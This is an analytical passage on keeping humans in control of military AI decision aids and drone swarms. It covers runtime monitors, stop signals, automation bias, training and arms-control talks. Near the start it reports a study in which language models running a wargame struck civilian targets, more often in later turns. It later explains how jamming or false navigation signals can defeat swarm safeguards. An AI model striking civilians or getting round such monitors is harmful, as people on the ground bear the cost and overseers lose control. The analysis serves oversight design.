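A decision aid can pass a test and fail in use if the test is shorter or simpler than the work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows why length matters. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three language models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six imaginary countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions a turn from a list ranging from diplomacy to air strikes.

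Countries attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of the runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA-3.1. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after four turns would have made the models look much safer.

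These numbers are weak evidence about today's systems, because all three models are now old. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. With 30 runs per model, the true rate for the model that scored 16.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

The models also acted as governments, with no officer reviewing their choices, so the benchmark does not measure whether people would have followed them. A test of a decision aid has to include the people who will use it, with the real screen and time limit and a shift of realistic length. Testing also has to continue after deployment because, as the ICRC warns, machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no test could anticipate.

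### Spending the time on the riskiest cases

Most of these measures are too slow to use on every case. At 200 recommendations an hour, one reviewer has 18 seconds for each. A 30-second wait before each one would add up to 100 minutes. The extra 14 seconds for answering before seeing the recommendation would take up 47 minutes of the hour.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend matching the amount of oversight to the risk. For example, a reviewer with one hour for 200 cases could give each of the riskiest 20 one minute and each of the rest 13.3 seconds, instead of giving every case 18 seconds. The reviewer would then have time to judge the riskiest cases before seeing the aid's recommendation.

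Whether this catches more errors depends on how the reviewer picks the 20. Suppose that 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 35% of errors when spending 13.3 seconds on each recommendation, 40% at 18 seconds and 80% at a minute. These catch rates are illustrative.

| Errors among the 20 "riskiest" cases | Caught with 18 seconds for every case | Caught with selective checking |
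|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 1 of 10, as expected by chance | 4 | 4.0 |
| None | 4 | 3.5 |

On these assumptions, the ranking only has to be slightly better than chance. A ranking based on the aid's own confidence could be worse than chance, because it puts mistakes made with high confidence at the bottom. The age of the record and disagreement between sources are safer signs of a possible error. The number of people nearby shows how much harm an error could do, so a case with many people nearby is worth checking even if an error is unlikely.

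Checking some lower-ranked cases at random can reveal risky ones that the ranking missed. If a reviewer has an hour for 200 cases and spends a minute on each of the 20 ranked riskiest, spending a minute on each of five random cases from the other 180 leaves 12 seconds for each of the remaining 175. If the reviewer spends only 70% of the hour on checks, each of the 180 gets 7.3 seconds, even without random checks. That is barely enough to read a label, so the unit would need a second reviewer or a shorter list.

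## How can a swarm be kept safe when its supervisor cannot step in in time?

Engineers have to decide in advance what a swarm must never do and equip each drone to enforce those limits. A small, separate device can react much faster than a person to stop a drone from leaving its area. But it cannot check whether the drone is searching the right house or following the right vehicle, so a swarm can stay within every limit and still do serious harm.

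### Three minutes in a California harbor

On June 23, 2025, during a U.S. Navy test, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

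Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. An operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the safety lock that kept the boat out of its autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 meters from every other object, which was presumably impossible on a tow line. The boat swerved from side to side until the support boat overturned. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. The incident lasted about three minutes, during which another captain steered between the drone and the man in the water and a third boat pulled him out.

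The trouble began with a mistaken human command, though Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, calls the boat a "rogue drone" that escaped human control. The captain had no control over it. The 80-meter rule was a safety measure, but it probably made things worse because nobody had designed it for a boat under tow. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. Neither change clearly gives a tow captain a way to stop the boat.

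People can also react too slowly when they have the means to act. In 2013 a drone hit the American warship *Chancellorsville*, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. In its report, the Navy blamed a faulty control system, but also the crew for doing too little to stop the drone and a control tower for reacting slowly, according to Claims Journal (2014).

### From hazards to target rates

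In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong, judge how bad each outcome would be, set a maximum rate for it and assign safeguards. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) does this for a swarm searching thinly populated land, out of its pilot's sight. It takes its severity ratings and target rates from civil aviation. The last column of the table below applies each target, treated as a rate per drone, to 50 drones that fly 1,000 hours each.

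| Hazard | Severity | Must stay below, per flight hour | Main safeguards | Expected events at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision of several drones | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Swarm planning, collision avoidance, a virtual boundary | 0.00005 |
| Unauthorized control of the swarm | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Encrypted, authenticated messages | 0.00005 |
| Uncontrolled crash of one drone | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Two flight computers, a separate safety monitor | 0.005 |
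| Loss of the control link | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Spare radios, automatic return | 0.5 |
| Failure to detect the search target | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Other drones take over the search area | 50 |

The chance of at least one crash is 50 × 1,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.005, or about 1 in 200. The target is strict even though few people live below, because an out-of-control drone could leave its area and hit a civil aircraft or another drone.

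The last row looks odd for a rescue. A drone that flies safely over an injured hiker without detecting them causes no aviation accident, so the accepted rate for this failure in the analysis is 10,000 times the rate for a crash. A rescue service would need a second analysis that treats the hiker's death as the main hazard.

Giacomossi and colleagues calculate an overall rate only for single crashes. They also consider whether corrupted data from the swarm software could cause a collision, but they compare that risk with the target for a single crash rather than their stricter collision target. If the software proposed a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the safety monitor missed 0.09% of these paths, nine would get through in 100 million hours. That rate meets the crash target but is 90 times the collision target. The collision-avoidance system would stop some of these paths, but Giacomossi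 and colleagues do not estimate how many.

### One fault in every drone

The figure of 0.005 crashes is based on the drones failing separately. Drones with the same software can fail together, for instance when an unusual navigation message reaches all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a fault brings down all 50 drones during those 1,000 hours. That adds 0.5 expected crashes, a hundred times the original figure.

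Ruling this out by flying more hours is impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one per 10 million flight hours takes about 30 million hours without a crash. Fifty drones flying day and night would need 68 years to do that, and the unusual message might never arrive in that time.

Duplicate equipment is also vulnerable to faults that disable both copies. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, each of two navigation channels fails about once in 10,000 hours, so they expect both to fail together only once in 100 million hours. If just 1% of failures affected both channels, the rate would be about once in a million hours, ten times the target. This is quite possible because both channels run the same navigation software. The swarm planner and the collision-avoidance software also share one computer, so if it fails, the drone loses both and its neighbors have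 to avoid it. The researchers warn that a fault in shared power or clock lines could also disable the monitor along with the computer it checks.

A mixed swarm is less likely to be lost all at once. Suppose half of the 50 drones run separately written software, and each version has an independent 1% chance of a fault that brings down all 25 drones using it. The chance of losing the whole swarm falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least half of it roughly doubles, to 2%. This is a good trade for a search, which 25 drones can still finish, though more slowly. It doesn't make people on the ground any safer from falling drones, because the expected number of crashes is still 0.5.

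Aircraft with different airframes can run the same software. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), the test pilot Greg Search explains that all versions of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed planes meant to fly alongside fighters, share an autonomy core. A fault in that core could affect every version.

Mixing systems also adds faults in the connections between them. In another Navy test, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and one from a rival maker hit it and went over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. BNN Bloomberg's *The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) cites an anonymous source who blamed both this and the June accident on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

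### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Nobody can check in advance everything that complex swarm software might do, but a much simpler program, called a runtime monitor, can check each movement the software proposes against a few limits. If the movement would break one, the monitor overrides the software and starts a fallback, such as slowing down or landing. Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous checks on the monitor, the fallback and the basic flight controls.

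The monitor in the search design runs on separate hardware and applies three main rules:

- If a motor does not turn at the commanded speed, or the battery runs low, the drone has to fly more slowly.
- If the quality of satellite positioning drops too far, the drone lands.
- If radio contact with the swarm is lost or too weak, the drone returns to base.

Giacomossi and colleagues describe what should happen when one of a drone's motors loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds. By 100 milliseconds, it has limited the drone's speed and made the flight computer rebalance the other motors. Within half a second, when an operator would barely have noticed the alert, the neighboring drones have detected that the damaged drone can no longer hold its search path. They then change course to cover its area, and the damaged drone becomes a radio relay.

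The limit of 100 milliseconds depends on how fast a damaged drone tips over:

time available = √(2 × largest recoverable tilt / angular acceleration)

In the researchers' example, an imbalance of 60 newtons acts on a motor arm half a meter long, and the drone's moment of inertia is 0.25 kg·m². This gives an angular acceleration of 60 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 120 radians per second squared. The drone would reach its largest recoverable tilt, 30 degrees (0.52 radians), in about 93 milliseconds. A monitor that took the full 100 milliseconds allowed would be slightly too late for this worst-case fault, although Giacomossi and colleagues treat the example as supporting their limit. The milder fault in their scenario leaves more time. They have not yet built or flown the system, so nobody knows how fast the real monitor would be.

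The monitor also has to catch nearly every fault:

crash rate ≈ f × (1 − C) + m

Here *f* is the failure rate of the flight computer, assumed to be one in 10,000 hours. *C* is the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and *m* is the rate at which the monitor's own hardware fails undetected, assumed to be one in 100 million hours. *C* must be above 99.91% to keep the crash rate below one in 10 million hours. A monitor that caught 99% of failures would allow about one crash per million hours, ten times the limit.

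Testers could check this by deliberately causing faults. To show 99.91% with 95% confidence, they would need roughly 3,300 faults with no misses, and the faults would have to resemble those in real flights. The extra hardware is also too heavy for very small drones, so Giacomossi and colleagues intend the design for drones over 10 kilograms. That rules out many of the cheap drones that make large swarms affordable.

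A monitor that enforces its rules perfectly can still fail if the assumptions behind those rules are wrong. The search design states some of its assumptions, such as that the monitor has power and the sensors work. The Navy boat's 80-meter rule depended on nothing being tied to the boat, which nobody seems to have checked.

### How much room a boundary needs

A drone cannot stop the instant it reaches a boundary. The distance it needs is:

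stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

A drone flying at 20 meters per second and braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. A person who takes three seconds to react adds 60 meters, making the total 100. A monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second adds only 2. The monitor has to compare the stopping distance with the distance left to the boundary. If it waited until the drone crossed the boundary, the drone would stop 42 meters outside.

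The three-second figure also applies only if the operator is watching this drone. If the operator spends 20 seconds dealing with another drone first, this one travels a further 400 meters.

The difference determines how much of an area a swarm can use. Take a square with sides of 300 meters, in which every drone must be able to stop from full speed before the edge. If a person stops the drones, they can use only the middle 100 by 100 meters, or 11% of the area. With the monitor, they can use 52%. Slowing down makes most of the remaining area usable, since a drone flying at 5 meters per second needs only 3 meters to stop with the monitor.

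Tailwinds and position errors require a wider margin. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it needs somewhere to circle. At 20 meters per second and a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is about 41 meters. A mixed swarm therefore needs a separate margin and fallback for each type of drone.

A boundary also needs a time limit, because the situation inside it changes. Suppose a commander permits an attack on vehicles within one kilometer of where a scout saw them. At 10 meters per second, the vehicles can leave that circle in 100 seconds, and other vehicles can enter it. The permission should expire before then unless someone confirms it. Permission to search can safely last much longer, if battery charge and weather allow.

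### When the link fails

Greg Search points out that when a conventional aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of approved actions, so people know what it will do. Swarm designers have to choose those actions for every kind of lost link. Hovering drains the battery, and landing may put the drone in floodwater. If the drone carries on with its task, nobody can correct it.

In the search design, if the swarm loses contact with the ground station, the drones replan among themselves and continue, but a drone that loses contact with the swarm returns to base. Continuing makes sense when someone is still missing. An armed swarm that continued could attack after its commander had tried to call off the attack, so a safer rule for lost contact would let the drones keep watching but not fire.

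Designers also have to decide how long a drone should go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. With a limit of ten seconds, a drone flying at 20 meters per second travels 200 meters before it turns back. With a much shorter limit, drones would turn back every time they passed behind a building.

If all 50 drones lose contact with one another, they all return at the same time. Giacomossi and colleagues keep them apart by giving each drone its own altitude. With 10 meters between levels, 50 drones need 490 meters of vertical airspace, about four times the 120-meter ceiling for most civil drone flights. Sending them back in groups would require less height but more battery power.

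An enemy can trigger these fallbacks on purpose. Jamming the drones' radios would send the swarm home, and jamming satellite navigation would make it land, perhaps within the enemy's reach. False navigation signals could be worse, because the search design judges satellite positioning by a score that depends on where the satellites are in the sky, and that score can be good even when the calculated position is wrong. A drone could then cross its boundary while its instruments show it inside.

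Backup systems reduce the risk. The American company Leidos reports that its uncrewed ship Seahawk can switch to other communication links if the main one fails and reached its waypoints without GPS in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*. A spare link is useless if the ship controlling the drones has sunk, a problem raised in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. Someone has to decide before the mission which ship would take over, or whether the drones would stop.

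### Stopping the whole group

A command to stop works only on the drones that receive it. If each of 100 drones has an independent 99% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them receive it is 37%, and on average one keeps going. Repeating the command helps if the failures are random, but not if a concrete wall is blocking the signal.

It is often safer to do the opposite and have the supervisor's station send a regular signal that permits the swarm to continue. Any drone that stops receiving the signal goes to its fallback, so no drone can carry on because it missed a message. The drawback is that a jammer can end the mission. A rescue service can usually accept that, but a navy relying on a swarm to protect a ship from missiles may not be able to.

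Stopping can also be dangerous. In the July collision, a boat that was still moving hit the stalled one. A stop command therefore needs a plan for where each drone goes and in what order, and the drones still moving need the positions of those that have stopped.

The people closest to the drones may need a stop control too. In the harbor, the towing captain saw the danger first but could do nothing. Each extra control makes an accidental stop more likely, but in a harbor or a rescue camp that is usually a smaller risk than having nobody nearby who can stop the swarm.

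### Handing work to the swarm when the operator is overloaded

Adaptive autonomy shifts tasks between the operator and the software as the operator's workload changes. Sensors record the operator's brain activity, heart rhythm, breathing or eye movements, and software uses these readings to estimate the workload. When the estimate exceeds a set level, the swarm takes over more tasks. Longo cites studies suggesting that this can prevent overload and fatigue, but does not report how large the benefit is.

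The estimates will sometimes be wrong. In the OFFSET trial, which measured workload but did not shift tasks in response, 3.1% of readings showed overload. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of overload and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other readings. At the trial's overload rate, only 22% of its alarms would be real, so nearly four in five handovers would take work from someone who was coping. During the trial's busiest demonstration, when about 16% of readings showed overload, 63% of the alarms would be real. The sensor is therefore far more useful in a crisis than on a quiet shift, when it should perhaps only suggest a handover.

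Longo warns that errors may do more harm to people whose bodies or attention work differently from those of the people whose data trained the software. Operators may not be able to see why a task has moved, and an employer could later use the sensor readings to decide promotions or discipline. Operators who fear such use have a reason to refuse the sensors, but refusing is hard in an armed force.

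A more basic objection is that the system hands the most decisions to the software when the operator is least able to check them. Suppose the swarm makes 100 decisions in a quiet hour and the operator checks half, leaving 50 unchecked. In a busy hour it makes 400 and the operator checks 10%, leaving 360 unchecked. If 1% of decisions are wrong, unchecked errors rise from 0.5 to 3.6 an hour, and the software's error rate may well be higher in a crisis. Longo adds that handing over difficult cases can erode people's judgement.

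The argument for handing control to software is that an operator who is too busy to check the swarm is also too busy to do its work, and without a handover, drones may wait for instructions while their batteries run down. This is convincing for routes, spacing and battery changes, where a monitor can enforce the limits, but not for deciding whether a vehicle is hostile or a building is empty. For those decisions, an overloaded operator needs fewer drones in the air or a second operator, rather than software that decides alone. Longo also recommends letting operators see why autonomy levels shift and override the change.

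### Problems that single-drone tests miss

A drone that passes every test alone can still cause trouble in a group. In Raytheon's swarm, a drone with a low battery automatically called for a replacement. If 30 drones take off together, their batteries will run low at about the same time, and the 30 returning drones and their 30 replacements may cross paths near the launch site. A test with one drone and one replacement would not reveal this problem.

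Testers cannot try every combination of drone conditions either. In the search design, each drone reports three subsystems as normal, degraded or failed, which gives 27 possible conditions per drone and more than 10<sup>71</sup> combinations for 50 drones. Teams have to sample these, mostly in simulation, and then repeat the most worrying ones with real drones and deliberate faults. A simulation can only reveal problems that it models. OFFSET's simulated vehicles never blocked one another, so the simulation could not have shown a traffic jam. Giacomossi and colleagues describe how to test software that replans unpredictably as an unsolved problem.

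Operators may not be able to tell a fault from a correct but unexpected maneuver. Greg Search argues that autonomous aircraft will sometimes make such maneuvers, and that pilots should judge each surprise on its merits instead of assuming a malfunction. Search wants a manual that rates risk by how hard a task is for the software and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. That could work for a pilot with one or two uncrewed aircraft. With 50 drones, nobody has time to judge each surprise, so the fixed limits have to apply even when an unexpected maneuver is correct.

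### Staying inside the limits and choosing correctly

In August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat traveling at about 20 knots ran into an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie. The research boat was holding its position as intended, in a mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. This mode did nothing to avoid other boats, and the motorboat could cover 150 feet in less than five seconds. Only about a foot of the research boat's hull showed above the water. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the research boat's navigation cameras were off and its remote pilot was working from home. Accident investigators found the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient for an area with so many pleasure boats, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026).

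Better sensors could deal with an approaching boat, because software can measure distance and speed. A monitor can be simple because it compares a few measurements with fixed limits, but no such measurement separates a soldier from a civilian. To check a decision about whether a vehicle carries soldiers or a family, the monitor would need its own classifier, about as complex as the one it checks and possibly prone to the same mistakes.

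Simple rules can still prevent some of the worst actions. A monitor could keep weapons locked within a set distance of a known hospital, or until a person confirms the target. However, the distance rule depends on an accurate map. In Minab, a no-strike zone based on the military's outdated database would not have covered the school.

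## What can training, command and law do about over-reliance?

Training can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it seems to do less to help them notice what an aid has missed. Commanders probably have more influence, because they decide how many people check the output, how much time those people get and which mistakes count against them. Laws and directives mostly call for training and human judgment without setting a measurable level of either.

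### Teaching people where the aid fails

Operators need to know the conditions in which an aid makes mistakes, such as snow or shrunken pictures, and to practise on examples of those mistakes. A general warning is not enough. The Australian trainees had one, but it did not specify which labels to check.

The experiments on such training are small and fairly old. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on a simulated flight. Participants taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the automation did not report. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Requiring a second person to approve a target may therefore add little protection if both people are looking at the same screen.

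Experiencing an aid's mistakes during training seems to reduce over-reliance more than hearing about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. The students who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. The study did not test soldiers or rescuers, or show that the benefit lasts for months.

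Training also goes out of date when the software changes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots. Two crashes less than six months apart killed 346 people, and the pilots did not react as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed. Maven's users face a milder version of this problem after the dozens of changes that followed the Minab strike. Someone who qualified on the old version may not know which checks the new one runs.

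### Skills that fade

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

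The software may not have caused all of the decline. The study did not assign patients at random, and the doctors may have been busier in the second period, when the total number of examinations rose to 1,382. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived, and loss of unaided skill cannot easily explain that.

Pilots are a closer comparison. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. They could still fly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

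Targeting and disaster mapping consist mainly of that kind of thinking, so they may be more vulnerable than tasks that depend on trained hands. But the size of the effect probably wouldn't be the same as in colonoscopy. Those doctors examined patients all the time, whereas a triage medic may go months without a mass-casualty incident and lose skill from lack of practice, with or without AI. To separate the two causes, an armed force would have to compare units that train with the aid to units that train without it.

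Drills with the aid switched off could slow the loss of skill and would also measure it. If an analyst who is right 77% of the time without help takes a drill of 100 cases, the score has a margin of error of about eight points, so a modest decline would be hard to detect. For the combined score of a unit of 20 such analysts, the margin is about two points. The commander would also learn from the drill how many targets or streets the unit can handle by hand, which is the number to plan with if the software fails.

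### How two services ran similar weapons

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can identify aircraft and fire at them automatically while a person watches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the two services taught their crews to treat this automation differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to crews' confidence. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, a Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

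On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can identify it manually even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty.

The comparison suggests that doctrine and training affect reliance, but it does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. An Aegis ship, the *Vincennes*, shot down the Iranian airliner, and the manual appeared three years later, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster. The manual also required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not send the right signal, so a crew that distrusted its equipment, as the manual taught, could still fire at an airliner with a broken transponder.

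### What commanders reward

When software works faster than people, organizations are tempted to cut staff. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that this puts pressure on commanders to do more with less. They recommend matching the speed and number of decisions to the risk, and identifying where an AI tool reduces the number of staff a unit needs and where it only helps existing staff.

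A commander could limit how many recommendations each reviewer approves per hour and let the rest wait. Reviewers would also need authority to hold a doubtful item without asking permission. A superior who releases it anyway should have to sign for the decision. Such an order suits fixed targets and damage maps, which can wait, but not an incoming missile.

Staff also respond to which mistakes get them into trouble. Let *A* be the blame for approving a wrong recommendation, *R* the blame for rejecting a right one, and *p* the chance that the recommendation is right. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will approve when:

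p > A / (A + R)

The rule for weighing false alarms against misses also applies when a reviewer weighs blame instead of harm. Suppose a wrongful rejection brings five times as much blame as a wrongful approval, which the reviewer can attribute to the software. To minimize blame, the reviewer will approve any strike with more than a 17% chance of being right, even if the harm of a wrongful strike calls for a 90% chance. Redesigning the screen will not fix this, because the incentive comes from how blame is assigned.

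Commanders can reduce over-reliance by not counting approvals of an algorithm's recommendations as output, and by investigating a sample of approvals as carefully as they investigate rejections. They should not penalize only mistaken approvals, though, because a rescue dispatcher who is punished only for wasted trips will ignore alerts that deserve a search.

### Responsible-AI officers and incident reports

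*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a brief by Probasco and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a "Responsible AI officer" in military units, modeled on the safety officer that many units already have. This officer would answer operators' questions, pass on new findings about a system's limits and report errors to a higher authority.

The brief combines this with tests of people and units. Operators would train in the classroom and through practice, and those involved in lethal decisions would have to pass an exam. Units would need regular certification, because an aid that worked last year may not suit a new enemy or terrain. Commanders would decide when and where a unit may use an aid, and would withdraw it if conditions changed.

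Incident reports matter because a single unit sees too few errors to recognize a pattern. Suppose an aid misreads a certain type of roof once in 2,000 uses, and each unit uses it 500 times a month. A unit would see the error about once every four months and might dismiss it as a fluke. A central file for 40 such units would receive about ten reports a month, if the units noticed and reported every error.

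People report fewer mistakes when a report can end their career. In American civil aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them, rather than to the regulator, which could. An armed force could set up a similar system for errors that someone caught in time. Probasco and colleagues also want some reports to be public, partly because another country might mistake an AI failure for an attack.

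These proposals are sensible, but they are based on analogy with other safety programs, and the brief reports no trial of them. Their success would depend largely on whom the officer reports to, because an officer whose promotion depends on the commander will find it hard to object to that commander's pace.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a person and software share control, the person nearest the system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

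In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators faulted both the operator behind the wheel, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's poor safety practices. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is at fault. Punishing only the operator leaves in place the conditions that made the mistake likely.

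A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is in a similar position. The reviewer's name is on the approval, although someone else chose the software, the staffing and the pace. The reviewer has formal authority over the decision but lacks meaningful human control, which requires understanding what the system is doing and being able to change it.

Adding senior reviewers does not solve over-reliance if they all depend on the same software. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a hypothetical strike on a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the software for new options, and it suggests a weapon with a larger blast and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer then use that estimate to weigh the strike. If the estimate is too low, they may all approve an unlawful attack even though they followed the procedure.

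### Errors that people still catch

Supporters of human control reply that people catch errors that software makes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar had not confirmed the missiles and a real attack would probably have involved many more. In 2026, officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after examining the intelligence behind the report. The West Point cadets also kept most of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

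In each case, people could base their judgment on more than the machine's answer. These cases don't show how often human review works, because a mistake that a reviewer misses may never come to light. People also make such mistakes without software. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on a Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, though its title is a reminder that this judgment can fail badly.

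The reply therefore justifies keeping a person involved in the decision when that person has independent evidence and time to use it, but it gives little support to a rule that only requires someone to press a button.

### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not fix a level, so what is appropriate can differ between a ship's missile defense and a drone over a city. It also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

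The directive binds the department but is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive applies to weapons, so a tool that only recommends targets generally falls outside it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the review is.

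On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, as CSIS notes, to review it every year after that. The order is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon had still not released the update in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

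Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. Congress could also put limits into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If it became law, the Pentagon could not remove it by revising a directive. But "authority" could still mean a quick approval unless the law also addressed the time and evidence available for a decision.

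### The declaration and the UN talks

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on automated systems. The declaration, an American initiative supported by more than 50 countries, covers decision aids as well as weapons. It is not legally binding and includes no inspections.

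Countries have also been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts produced the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of what an agreement might contain. One clause says that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Others call for training, a way to switch weapons off in time, and limits on the area, duration and number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. States would also have to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict.

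The clause on automation bias was only a recommendation. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the experts to turn that part of the text into legal requirements. The definition of an autonomous weapon was a bigger obstacle because it covered only systems that identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". It would exclude Lavender because a person approves its output, however little time that person takes.

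The experts adopted a weaker version in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries also removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. That requirement would have addressed over-reliance most directly, though it would have needed a standard for the review.

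The text still requires human control and judgment. In the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair also mentions a broad range of risk-reduction measures but does not name automation bias among them. Countries interpret the requirement for human control and judgment differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant human control.

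On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed to start drawing up rules. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

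Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Separate talks would probably produce stronger rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

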